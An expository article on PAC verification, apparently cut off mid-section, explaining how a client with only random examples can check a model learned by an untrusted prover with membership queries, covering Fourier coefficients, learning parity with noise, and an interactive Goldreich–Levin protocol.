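# Verifying a function learned by an untrusted trainer who alone can query the target

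## The setting: one party can query the target, the other sees only random examples

PAC verification is a branch of computational learning theory that studies how to check the result of machine learning when the party that did the learning may be dishonest. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical account of learning from examples. One party learns an unknown function and hands over a model of it. The other party, which has less or poorer data, must decide whether to accept the model.

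*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual illustration, in which a client who wants a model outsources the work to a company. The company promises to train a deep neural network on a big server farm, using good data that the client does not have. Suppose the company can also query the target function on any input it chooses, while the client has only random examples. When the company delivers a model, what can the client establish about it without trusting the company?

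Cryptographic protocols for delegating computation let a client confirm that a company ran a given program on a given input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is not enough to verify learning, because the company may have run the promised training procedure correctly on skewed data, and even with good data a neural network can get stuck at a poor solution. PAC verification therefore checks the quality of the model, regardless of how the company produced it. Shafer (2023), in *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, sees a use for it wherever the parties are unequal. A small business or a private citizen, for example, could delegate a learning task to a corporation or a government and still hold it to account.

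The subject draws on two lines of work from the 1980s, learning theory and interactive proofs. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) introduced the PAC model, and Dana Angluin (1987) studied learners who can ask about inputs they choose. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker one that a statement is true by exchanging messages and using randomness. Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff combined the two in a paper circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) credits them with the idea of PAC verification, and credits Saachi Mutreja and Shafer with extending it to more general statistical algorithms.

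### Two kinds of access

The target function f is the unknown function that the model should imitate. In most of what follows, f takes a string of n bits and returns one of two labels. The company, called the prover, learns f and tries to convince the client, called the verifier, to accept the result. Each has an oracle, a source that returns data when called.

The verifier's oracle supplies random examples. On each call, it draws an input x at random, independently of earlier draws, and returns x with its label f(x). The prover's oracle answers membership queries, so the prover can choose any x and get f(x). The term "membership query" comes from problems like Angluin's, where the question is whether a string belongs to some set.

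Being able to choose inputs can be a large advantage. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and someone wants to know whether the seventh bit affects the label. With membership queries, they can ask for an input's label, flip the seventh bit and ask again. With random examples, they would almost surely not see such a pair even in a million draws, because there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Statistical analysis of the examples can sometimes make up for this, but under a standard hardness assumption, learning parity with noise (LPN), there are classes of functions for which no efficient substitute exists.

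Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, call this difference in access a qualitative gap between the parties. They also consider quantitative gaps, where both parties use the same kind of data but the verifier needs less of it.

### What counts as a good model

A hypothesis h is the function that learning produces; in practice, the trained model. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a freshly drawn example (x, y):

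error(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

Whether an error of 15% is good depends on what else was available. So the theory fixes a benchmark class, a set of functions such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and compares h with the best member of that set. In realizable learning, some member of the class has zero error. Agnostic learning does without that assumption, and its goal is

error(h) ≤ α · (best error in class) + ε

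Here ε > 0 is an additive allowance and α ≥ 1 is a multiplicative one. Ordinary agnostic learning has α = 1, while semi-agnostic learning allows a larger α. The whole procedure fails with probability at most δ. The "probably" in PAC refers to 1 − δ and the "approximately" to ε.

A guarantee with a large α is useful only when the class contains a function close to the target. If the best function in the class errs on 1% of inputs and ε is 0.02, raising α from 1 to 2 moves the permitted error from 3% to 4%, which few clients would mind. But if the best function errs on 25%, α = 2 permits an error above one half, and tossing a coin would meet the goal.

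The benchmark also allows a claim of absence to count as a learning result. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a genetic study reporting that no variant on a certain chromosome is associated with a disease. The benchmark class contains one function for each variant, which predicts the disease for carriers of that variant and no one else, along with the two constant functions "always" and "never". The study's claim then means that one of the constant functions has error within ε of the best in the class, which nobody can confirm by examining that constant function alone.

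In the realizable case, the client hardly needs a protocol, because a low measured error is enough to accept the hypothesis. In the agnostic case, the difficulty is that the client must also learn something about the best error in the class.

### The two assumptions

Let D be the distribution from which labelled examples (x, y) come, and X the set of inputs. For learning with membership queries under uniform inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues consider distributions with two properties:

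1. The marginal distribution of D over X is uniform.
2. D has a target function f: X → {1, −1} for which P₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D[y = f(x)] = 1.

The marginal distribution is the distribution of the inputs without their labels. Under the first assumption, every string of n bits is equally likely. The verifier can therefore generate unlabelled inputs from the same distribution by flipping coins, so only labels are scarce. The assumption is strong, because real data such as photographs and medical records do not look like uniformly random bits. The verifier also cannot easily test whether it holds. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, recall that testing whether a distribution over n-bit strings is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

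The second assumption is that the target is noiseless, meaning that each input x always has the same label. Gur and colleagues call this the functional version of agnostic learning. In the distributional version, the same x can have different labels, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes.

The second assumption says that some function f determines the labels, but it doesn't limit how far f lies from the benchmark class. "Noiseless" therefore does not mean "realizable", and confusing the two would make the problem look easier than it is. Goldwasser and colleagues note in a footnote that f need not be a member of the class, so the case is still agnostic.

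The best error in a benchmark class can be above zero even when there is no noise. Suppose the target is the AND of two bits, which is true only when both are true, and the class contains two functions, one that copies the first bit and one that copies the second. Copying the first bit is wrong only when that bit is true and the second is false, which is one input in four. Copying the second bit is wrong equally often, so the best error in the class is ¼.

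### PAC verification

A protocol for PAC verification is a pair of algorithms, one for the verifier and one for an honest prover. Both parties know ε and δ, and each has its own oracle and private coin flips. Under the two assumptions above, the verifier's oracle gives random examples from D, and the prover's oracle answers queries to f. The parties exchange messages, and then the verifier outputs either a hypothesis h or "reject". In the simplest case, the prover's first message is a finished model and the remaining messages concern its quality. The verifier may also build h itself from what the prover supplies.

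We call a hypothesis good if it meets the agnostic goal stated earlier for the chosen α and ε. The protocol must satisfy two conditions for every distribution D in the family under study.

- Completeness: when the prover is honest, P[h ≠ reject and h is good] ≥ 1 − δ.
- Soundness: for every prover whatsoever, P[h ≠ reject and h is not good] ≤ δ.

The probabilities are taken over the random examples and the coin flips. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A verifier that always rejects is perfectly sound, and one that accepts whatever it receives succeeds whenever the prover is honest.

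Soundness means that the client accepts a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ. It does not require the prover to be honest, so a prover who tells a few harmless lies may well pass. A hostile prover can also force a rejection at any time by sending nonsense, which may leave the client without a hypothesis.

The words "every prover" include provers with unlimited computing power. This requirement fits the setting, even though no company has such power, because the client turned to the company for its greater strength and cannot audit its machines. A guarantee that held only against provers below a certain strength would depend on a guess about someone else's resources, and usually also on a conjecture that some computational problem is hard. Such conjectures sometimes turn out to be false. In Bun and colleagues' version of the definition, the cheating prover may even depend on D, so it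 may know the source of the examples completely. It still does not know which random examples the verifier drew or how the verifier's coins fell, and a verifier can exploit this.

The honest prover, by contrast, must be efficient. A protocol is doubly efficient when the verifier and the honest prover both run in polynomial time. Goldwasser and colleagues require this, with time and data polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ), and possibly in quantities that describe the class. Otherwise even an honest company could not carry out the prover's part.

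Another reason to require an efficient honest prover is that the model becomes trivial without this requirement, as Gur and colleagues prove. If the honest prover has unlimited computation and the target is noiseless, a verifier can handle any class of Boolean functions, under any input distribution, with a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε. The prover searches the whole class for the best function and then proves that it searched correctly. This works even for the class of all functions computable by polynomial-size circuits, which no efficient learner can learn under standard cryptographic assumptions, even with membership queries in the realizable case. The interesting protocols therefore require only a feasible amount of work from an honest prover and give a dishonest one no advantage for doing more.

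Verification is proper if the verifier outputs only members of the benchmark class (or "reject"), and improper if its output h may come from outside that class. Improper output is often good enough, since the goal restricts only the error of h, not its form. The distinction matters to a client who wants, for example, a small decision tree because people can read one.

It also matters for which distributions the two conditions hold. Bun and colleagues distinguish three cases:

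| Version | Completeness holds for | Soundness holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free | every distribution | every distribution |
| Distribution-specific | distributions with one fixed marginal | distributions with that same marginal |
| Testable | distributions with one fixed marginal | every distribution |

Protocols that assume uniform inputs belong in the middle row. If the client's inputs are not uniform, such a protocol may accept a bad model, because its guarantees no longer apply. A testable protocol would be safer, because a wrong assumption about the inputs could make it reject needlessly but, except with probability δ, would not make it accept a bad model.

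### Parities and Fourier coefficients

Much of the work under uniform inputs uses one family of functions as building blocks. A parity tells whether the number of ones among a chosen set S of input bits is odd. The algebra is simplest with −1 for true and 1 for false, because a parity is then just a product:

χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S

Each true bit contributes a factor of −1, so the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the chosen bits are true. For the empty set, the product is the constant 1.

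Every real-valued function of n such bits is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derive the uniqueness from a count: there are 2ⁿ parities, they are orthonormal, and the space of functions has dimension 2ⁿ. The weights f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f. For the AND of two bits the sum is

AND(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

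With both bits false, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ − ½ = 1, which represents false. With both true, x₁ = x₂ = −1 and the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, which represents true. The two mixed inputs correctly give 1.

A coefficient is an average over uniform inputs, f̂(S) = E[f(x) · χ_S(x)]. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) calculates the constant term for this same function, there in the guise of the maximum of two ±1 values: it equals 1 on three quarters of the inputs and −1 on the rest, so the coefficient is ¾ − ¼ = ½. In general, the product f(x) · χ_S(x) is 1 where the function and the parity agree and −1 where they differ. It follows that

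P[f(x) = χ_S(x)] = ½ + ½f̂(S)

Each Fourier coefficient therefore gives the error of predicting f with the corresponding parity. The coefficient of ½ on x₁ means that copying the first bit matches AND on three of the four inputs, which is the same error of ¼ as before. A negative coefficient means that the opposite of the parity predicts f better than a coin flip. A coefficient near zero means that the parity predicts f about as well as a coin flip.

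The expansion also shows how far a noiseless target can be from a benchmark class. Suppose f splits 20 bits into ten pairs, computes the AND of each pair, and outputs the parity of the ten results. In ±1 notation, f is the product of ten copies of the sum above, one for each pair. Multiplying these out gives one term for each of the 2²⁰ parities, with a coefficient of (½)¹⁰ or −(½)¹⁰, about 0.001 in size. Every parity, and the negation of every parity, therefore has an error between 49.9% and 50.1%, so none predicts f much better than random guessing, even though f is a fixed and quite simple rule.

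The coefficients of a function with values ±1 also obey a fixed budget, by Parseval's identity:

Σ_S f̂(S)² = E[f(x)²] = 1

For AND, the squared coefficients sum to ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. A coefficient is heavy, relative to a threshold τ, if its absolute value is at least τ. Each heavy coefficient contributes at least τ² to the sum, so there are at most 1/τ² of them. With τ = 0.1, that is at most 100, even when n = 100 and there are about 10³⁰ parities. The verifier can easily estimate any single coefficient by averaging f(x) · χ_S(x) over random examples, but finding out which coefficients are heavy is harder.

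A correct list of them is valuable because it leads straight to a hypothesis. Given a list L of sets, a learner estimates the coefficient for each and adds up the corresponding terms to get a function h. Because h takes real values, Goldwasser and colleagues measure its quality by squared loss, the average of (f(x) − h(x))². Rounding h to its sign gives an ordinary classifier whose error is never more than that loss, since wherever the sign is wrong the squared difference is at least 1. Parseval's identity, applied to f − h, splits the loss into two parts:

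E[(f(x) − h(x))²] = Σ_{S in L} (f̂(S) − ĥ(S))² + Σ_{S not in L} f̂(S)²

The first sum comes from imprecise estimates, and more examples shrink it. The second comes from coefficients missing from the list, so estimating the others more precisely doesn't reduce it. An unnecessary entry only gives the verifier a little more to estimate, but an omitted one adds the square of its coefficient to the loss. For example, if the list for AND omits x₁x₂, the remaining terms ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ have a squared loss of ¼ even if the verifier estimates their coefficients exactly.

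## What a test on random examples shows, and what it cannot show

The simplest check requires no interaction with the prover beyond receiving a hypothesis h. The verifier then draws fresh random examples and accepts h if it mislabels only a small fraction of them. In machine learning, this is called a held-out test. The examples have to be fresh because a prover who knew them in advance could deliver a hypothesis that stores their labels and is wrong everywhere else.

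### Measuring the error

Suppose the client wants an error of at most 10%. The verifier can't distinguish an error of 9.99% from one of 10.01% with a sample of reasonable size, so the test needs some slack. Goldwasser and colleagues set the threshold at nine tenths of the permitted error, here 9%. With enough examples, the verifier will usually accept a hypothesis whose true error is at most 8% and usually reject one whose true error is above 10%. It may accept or reject a hypothesis whose true error is in between.

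The verifier decides wrongly only if the measured error misses the true error by at least one percentage point in a particular direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, limits the chance of this. For m examples and a deviation t,

P[measured error ≥ true error + t] ≤ e^(−2mt²)

The same bound holds for a measured error that is too low. If the client wants to decide correctly with probability 0.9 in each case, then t = 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.1:

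m ≥ ln(10) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 11,513

About 11,500 examples are therefore enough, regardless of the length of the inputs or the size of the model. This figure is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the large fluctuations of an error near 50%. For errors near 10%, a normal approximation gives about 1,500. Lowering the chance of a mistake from one in ten to one in a million multiplies the bound by only six, but a gap one tenth as wide requires a hundred times as many examples.

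In the realizable case, the client needs only this test. The best error is zero, so an honest prover who learns well can get its error below 8%, and any hypothesis with error at most 10% is within ε = 0.1 of the best. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the argument still works if the best error is at most ε/2.

Learning the hypothesis can take far more examples than testing it. The usual measure of how many examples learning needs is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the benchmark class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For parities of n bits it is n. The n inputs with exactly one true bit can be labelled in every way, because the parity on S is true on the i-th of them exactly when S contains i. No set of n + 1 inputs can be, since it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ labellings and there are only 2ⁿ parities.

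Learning takes many examples when the VC dimension is large, because the labels a learner has seen may give no information about the others. If the target can be any labelling of d inputs, a learner who has seen half of the labels can only guess the rest. Under the worst-case input distribution, learning to error ε takes on the order of d/ε examples, even in the realizable case. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of ten million examples. The test takes 11,500 whatever the value of d, so the gap grows without limit as d increases.

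### A parity that the prover keeps to itself

The test fails in the agnostic case because it measures the hypothesis's error but not the lowest error in the benchmark class, which is what that error must be compared with. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits, the benchmark class contains all 2¹⁰⁰ parities, and S is a random set of the bits. The target f equals the parity χ_S except on a random tenth of the inputs, where it has the opposite label. These exceptions are fixed, so f is noiseless in the sense of the previous section.

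The coefficient of f on χ_S is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and χ_S has an error of 10%. By Parseval's identity, the squares of all the other coefficients add up to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the exceptions are random, this 0.36 is spread so thinly over the other parities that each of them, including the constant function (the parity on the empty set), has an error of 50% to many decimal places.

A dishonest prover finds χ_S but hides it and delivers the constant function instead. It claims that f looks random and that no parity does better than random guessing. The verifier runs the held-out test and measures an error close to 50%, which matches the prover's claim. But the hypothesis misses the goal, which permits an error of only 10% plus ε.

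If the prover had named S, the verifier could have checked it with only 58 random examples, which by Hoeffding's inequality are enough to distinguish an error of 10% from one of 50% with 99% confidence. But the prover claims that no such S exists, and to confirm that from examples alone, the verifier must rule out all 2¹⁰⁰ parities.

### Enough information, but no fast way to use it

A few hundred random examples give the verifier enough data to determine S. Suppose it has 400 and looks for a parity that agrees with at least 340 of the labels. The hidden parity should agree with about 360, so it will almost always pass. A wrong parity agrees with about 200, and by Hoeffding's inequality its chance of reaching 340 is at most e⁻⁹⁸. Multiplying this by the number of parities, about e⁶⁹, bounds the chance that any wrong parity passes at less than one in a trillion.

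The parity is hard to find. A machine that tried a billion billion parities per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Without the exceptions, Gaussian elimination would be a shortcut. If we write the labels as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which bits belong to S. Gaussian elimination solves m such equations in d unknowns in time of order md² (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026).

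Gaussian elimination adds equations together, which compounds their errors. If each equation is right 90% of the time, the sum of two is right 82% of the time, including the cases where both are wrong and their errors cancel. The sum of t equations is right with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8^t. For ten equations that is 55%, and for fifty it is 50.0007%, barely better than guessing.

At 100 bits the verifier can still get around this by repeatedly picking 100 independent equations, solving them, and testing the resulting parity on other examples. All 100 equations are correct in about one attempt in 38,000. An ordinary computer can make that many attempts quickly, so the verifier could catch this particular lie by itself. At 1,000 bits a few thousand examples still determine S, but the same method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

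### Learning parity with noise

Learning parity with noise, or LPN, is the general form of this problem. The learner receives uniformly random inputs labeled by a hidden parity, but noise flips each label independently with a fixed probability θ below one half. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the hardness assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random hidden parity with constant success probability for all sufficiently large input lengths.

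In LPN the same input can come with different labels, whereas the target f above always gives an input the same label. The verifier can't notice this difference unless an input repeats, and among a billion random inputs of 100 bits, the chance of any repetition is below one in a trillion. We can therefore imagine deciding whether an input is an exception only when it first comes up, and keeping that decision from then on. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* uses the same device for a different learning problem. So if LPN is hard, finding the hidden parity is hard for a verifier with random examples, even though the target is noiseless.

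A fixed target may also differ from a parity on inputs that an adversary chose. Learning the parity is then not much harder than with random noise. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) cites a theorem by Vitaly Feldman that turns any algorithm solving LPN with random noise in time T into one that handles adversarial noise in time T³. An algorithm by Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge can even find the parity in polynomial time if the errors in each group of examples satisfy a known polynomial equation.

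The fastest known algorithm for LPN is due to Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman (2003). It reduces the damage from adding equations by adding fewer of them, as Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, explain:

1. Divide the n bits into about ½ log n blocks.
2. Sort the examples into buckets, so that all inputs in a bucket agree on the last block.
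3. In each bucket, add one example to all the others. The last block of each sum is then zero.
4. Repeat with the next block, until combinations remain whose input has a single true bit. The label of such a combination is a vote on whether that bit belongs to S.

Each combination contains only about √n of the original examples. For n = 1,000 that is about 32, so a vote is right 50.04% of the time, and the majority of tens of millions of votes gives the answer. Filling the buckets takes the most time and examples, because random inputs rarely agree on a whole block. Both the time and the number of examples are 2^O(n/log n), which is better than trying all 2ⁿ parities but far from polynomial. Vadim Lyubashevsky (2005) reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for a small constant γ, but increased the time to 2^O(n/log log n). According to Kothari and colleagues, nobody has improved on the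 asymptotic bounds of these two algorithms in more than 20 years.

Kothari and colleagues also study the verifier's task when the parity is withheld, which is to certify that no parity fits the examples well. They give the first algorithm for this that is faster than exhaustive search. It too sorts the examples into buckets, but it combines all pairs within small groups. If some parity has an advantage b over guessing on the original examples, it has an advantage of at least b² on the combined ones. After the last round every input is zero, where all parities give the same answer, so counting the labels gives an upper limit on any parity's accuracy on the original examples. This limit is always valid, and it is close to one half when the labels are random. But the algorithm is as slow as the ones that search for the parity, so an ordinary client could not use it on long inputs. A later section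 shows that for some other classes, a prover can supply a short certificate that no member does well.

### How safe the assumption is

Nobody has proved that LPN is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence for its hardness is that many people have tried to solve it and failed. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a foundational assumption in cryptography that supports constructions ranging from secret-key to public-key encryption. They consider it a central open question whether the hardness of random LPN instances follows from the worst-case hardness of some problem.

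In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a long-standing assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis implied that no algorithm runs in time 2^o(n) on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses with three variables each. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm covers k-SAT, where clauses have some fixed length k. It does not improve on known algorithms for problems whose translation into 3-SAT needs many more variables. The obvious translation of LPN needs many more because each example involves about half the unknowns, and splitting it into short clauses adds new variables. Even a translation with no extra variables would not beat Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm, because the new algorithm's exponent, of order n log log n/√(log n), is larger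 than theirs.

At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on two cryptographic standards that rely on structured lattice problems, which are relatives of LPN that use arithmetic modulo a larger number. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a panel of cryptographers found the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. They also found that it gives no new method for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices.

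Other recent attacks apply to variants of LPN. *Spectral Method attacks Sparse LWE, Sparse LPN and Beyond* (Agrawal, Bagchi and Kumar, 2026) deals with examples that each involve only a few of the unknown bits. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) gives an attack for noise rates of order (log n)²/n, which shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. This attack first requires a very long computation on a fixed set of inputs. Neither attack solves standard LPN with a constant noise rate, such as 10%, in polynomial time.

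If someone found a fast algorithm for LPN, the verifier could find a hidden parity like the one above without help. A PAC verification protocol would stay sound, because soundness already covers provers with unlimited computing power.

### What membership queries change

An honest prover avoids this difficulty by querying a random input before and after flipping one bit, as in the previous section. If both labels agree with the hidden parity, they differ exactly when S contains that bit. Each label is an exception with probability 0.1, so both agree with the parity at least 80% of the time, whatever the pattern of exceptions. The prover repeats this with other random inputs and takes a majority vote.

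By Hoeffding's inequality, 52 random inputs are enough to get all 100 bits right with probability 0.99. The prover asks for the label of each input and of the 100 inputs that differ from it in one bit, which takes about 5,250 queries in all. For 1,000 bits, it needs about 64,000 queries, whereas the guessing method needed 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. In effect, the prover adds only two equations at a time and can choose two whose inputs differ in a single bit.

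This vote depends on the parity fitting the target well. If χ_S were right on only 70% of inputs, both labels in a pair might be right as rarely as 40% of the time, and the majority vote could be wrong. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Gur and colleagues use as a starting point, also needs queries, but it finds heavy Fourier coefficients even in this harder case. A verifier can run it through an untrusted prover and expose a withheld parity, as described in the next section.

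### Where the errors lie

Even a verifier who knows both the error of a hypothesis and the best error in the class knows only averages over uniform inputs. Suppose the inputs have 30 bits and the hypothesis has an error of 1%. It is then wrong on about 10.7 million of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) inputs. These errors can lie anywhere, so they could include every input that begins with seven particular bits, since those inputs make up only 1/128 of the total, or 0.78%. A client whose inputs all begin with those bits would get only wrong answers, even if the hypothesis had passed every test.

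A dishonest prover can arrange this on purpose and make the affected region much smaller. If a model with 100-bit inputs misbehaves only when the first 30 bits match a secret pattern, a test on 11,500 uniform examples has about a 1 in 93,000 chance of including any such input. The model still meets the goal of PAC verification, so accepting it does not violate soundness.

If no input is more than c times as likely in use as under the uniform distribution, the error in use is at most c times the uniform error. With c = 5, a uniform error of 1% can grow to at most 5%. In the example with seven fixed bits, c is 128, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. If the client can get labelled examples drawn from the inputs it will actually meet, it can measure the error on those inputs directly. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so 11,500 examples are enough there too.

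So a client must find out three separate things about a model: how large its error is, whether that error is near the best in the benchmark class, and how the model behaves on inputs drawn from a different distribution. Answering one may not answer the others. In the withheld-parity example, the verifier measured the constant function's error correctly but did not know that a far better parity existed. That hidden parity, χ_S, is the best in its class for the target, yet a client whose inputs all came from the exceptional tenth would find it wrong every time.

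## Checking a list of heavy Fourier coefficients: the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

To detect a withheld parity, the verifier needs a list of heavy Fourier coefficients that it can trust to be complete. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier can get one by running the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and having an untrusted prover answer the algorithm's membership queries. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how the verifier makes this safe by arranging the queries so that it can check some of the answers against examples it already has.

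### False entries and omissions

Suppose first that the prover sends a list of sets T and claims that these are all the sets with |f̂(T)| ≥ τ. The verifier can check any entry without the prover's help by estimating its coefficient. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 17,000 random examples give one coefficient to within 0.025 with probability 0.99. The verifier can use the same examples for every entry, and about 32,000 are enough for a hundred entries at once. It drops any entry that turns out to be light.

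Omissions are harder to detect. Parseval's identity sometimes rules them out, because the squared coefficients of a noiseless target sum to 1. If the squares of the listed coefficients sum to more than 1 − τ², no other coefficient can be heavy. For example, the AND of two bits has four coefficients of size ½, whose squares sum to 1. In the withheld-parity example, however, the coefficient of 0.8 contributes only 0.64, and the verifier cannot tell from the sum whether the remaining 0.36 comes entirely from many tiny coefficients or includes other heavy ones.

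So the verifier should compute the list itself from the target's labels at certain inputs, and ask the prover only for those labels.

### How Goldreich–Levin finds heavy coefficients with queries

From here on, we write labels as 0 and 1. Let ⊕ be addition modulo 2, applied bit by bit to strings, and let eᵢ be the string with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then x ⊕ eᵢ is x with bit i flipped. Let p_T(x) be the parity of the bits of x at the positions in T. Then p_T(x ⊕ y) = p_T(x) ⊕ p_T(y), and p_T(eᵢ) = 1 exactly when T contains i.

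The honest prover of the previous section compared the labels of x and x ⊕ eᵢ. This is unreliable for a coefficient of 0.1, where the parity matches the label on only 55% of inputs. The lecture notes *The Goldreich-Levin Theorem* point out that the errors in a pair need not be independent. In the worst case, exactly one of the two labels is wrong in 90% of pairs, so the majority vote gives the wrong answer.

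The algorithm avoids this by using only one label per vote. Suppose we knew p_T(x) for some random x. Then

f(x ⊕ eᵢ) ⊕ p_T(x)

would be a vote on whether T contains i, and it would be right whenever f agrees with the parity at the single point x ⊕ eᵢ. That point is uniformly random, so the vote is right 55% of the time however the errors are arranged. The majority of enough such votes settles bit i.

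The algorithm has to guess p_T(x), because T is what it is trying to find. Trevisan and Tulsiani (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 8*, calculate that a majority over 4/ε² points is correct with probability at least 15/16 if the parity matches the function on a ½ + ε fraction of inputs. For ε = 0.05 that is 1,600 points, and trying every combination of values for p_T at 1,600 independent points would take 2¹⁶⁰⁰ attempts. The algorithm can instead pick 11 random strings and use the 2,047 sums of their nonempty subsets as its points. The values of p_T at the 11 strings determine its value at every sum, so there are only 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations to try.

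Any two of the sums are independent, although two of them may determine a third. Pairwise independence is enough for Chebyshev's inequality, which uses an average's variance to bound the probability that it strays far from its expected value. *The Goldreich-Levin Theorem* credits this version of the proof to Rackoff.

The algorithm computes one candidate set for every combination of guessed bits. The correct combination for T very probably yields T, and most of the others yield sets whose coefficients are not heavy. A second heavy parity has its own correct combination among the same 2,048, so a single pass can find all the heavy parities. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* notes that the unwanted sets are then easy to remove by estimating each coefficient.

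Gur and colleagues introduce their own protocol using a version of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm without guessing. This version splits the set of all parities according to whether they contain bit 1, then bit 2, and so on, and discards any group whose squared coefficients have a small sum. Goldwasser and colleagues build on the guessing version.

### One round of the protocol

The interactive protocol repeats the same steps over many rounds. Each round uses m examples, where m depends on n and τ. For n = 100 and τ = 0.1, m is 26.

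1. The verifier draws m fresh random examples (x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₘ, f(xₘ)) and keeps them private. It also picks a secret index i* between 1 and n at random.
2. It flips bit i* in each of the m inputs. Let H be the set of all sums of the resulting strings xⱼ ⊕ e_{i*}, including the empty sum, which is the all-zero string. The verifier picks a random basis of H, meaning a smallest set of strings whose sums give all of H, and sends it to the prover.
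3. For every z in H and every i from 1 to n, the prover sends back a label for z ⊕ eᵢ. An honest prover gets these labels by querying f.
4. The verifier looks up the prover's labels for x₁, …, xₘ. They are among the answers, because flipping bit i* a second time turns xⱼ ⊕ e_{i*} back into xⱼ. If any of them differs from the label in the verifier's own example, the verifier rejects.
5. Otherwise, the verifier runs the guessing algorithm on the prover's answers. It tries every combination of values for p_T on the basis, which determines p_T on all of H. For each i, it takes the majority of answer(z ⊕ eᵢ) ⊕ p_T(z) over all nonzero z in H. It adds two sets to its list, one with the indices whose majority is 1 and one with those whose majority is 0.

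The second set handles negative coefficients. For the AND of the first two bits, the coefficient on {1, 2} is −½, so f agrees with the opposite of the parity of those bits on three quarters of inputs. This reverses all the majorities, giving 0 for bits 1 and 2 and 1 for the others. The set of indices whose majority is 0 is therefore {1, 2}.

A case with 5 bits and two examples shows how the known inputs disappear among the queries. Let x₁ = 10100, x₂ = 01111 and i* = 2. Flipping the second bit gives 11100 and 00111, whose sum is 11011. The prover receives a random basis of H, perhaps 11011 and 00111, and must label these 20 inputs:

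| Flipped bit | z = 00000 | z = 11100 | z = 00111 | z = 11011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000 | 01100 | 10111 | 01011 |
| 2 | 01000 | 10100 | 01111 | 10011 |
| 3 | 00100 | 11000 | 00011 | 11111 |
| 4 | 00010 | 11110 | 00101 | 11001 |
| 5 | 00001 | 11101 | 00110 | 11010 |

The verifier already knows the labels of 10100 and 01111 in the second row. From the prover's view, the two known inputs are equally likely to be in any of the five rows and in any two of the last three columns, which gives 15 possibilities. One false answer in the last three columns therefore has a 2 in 15 chance of falling on a known input.

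Both secrets are necessary. With n = 100, if the verifier sent the strings xⱼ ⊕ e_{i*} instead of a random basis, the prover would know which 26 inputs in each row it had to answer truthfully. It could answer those 2,600 inputs truthfully and lie about the other 6.7 billion. If the prover knew i*, it could answer truthfully throughout row i* and lie in the other 99. Row i determines whether bit i belongs to a recovered set, so reversing every answer in row 12 alone would make each heavy set on the list wrong about bit 12.

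### Why a dishonest prover fails

Goldwasser and colleagues divide the rounds by the share of the prover's answers in each row that are false, excluding the column z = 0, which the majority vote does not use. The threshold is τ/4, or 2.5% for τ = 0.1.

**More than τ/4 of the answers in some row are false.** The inputs xⱼ are uniformly random, and flipping a fixed bit of a uniformly random string leaves it uniformly random. The set H therefore has the same distribution whatever i* is, and seeing its basis tells the prover nothing about i*. With probability 1/n, the row with the lies is the one that the verifier checks. Each known input is then equally likely to be any input in that row outside the first column, so even a single known input meets a false answer with probability above τ/4. Because every input has one fixed label, a false answer there contradicts the verifier's example, and the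 verifier rejects. The chance of catching the prover is thus at least

(1/n) · (τ/4) = τ/(4n)

per round. For n = 100 and τ = 0.1 this is 1 in 4,000.

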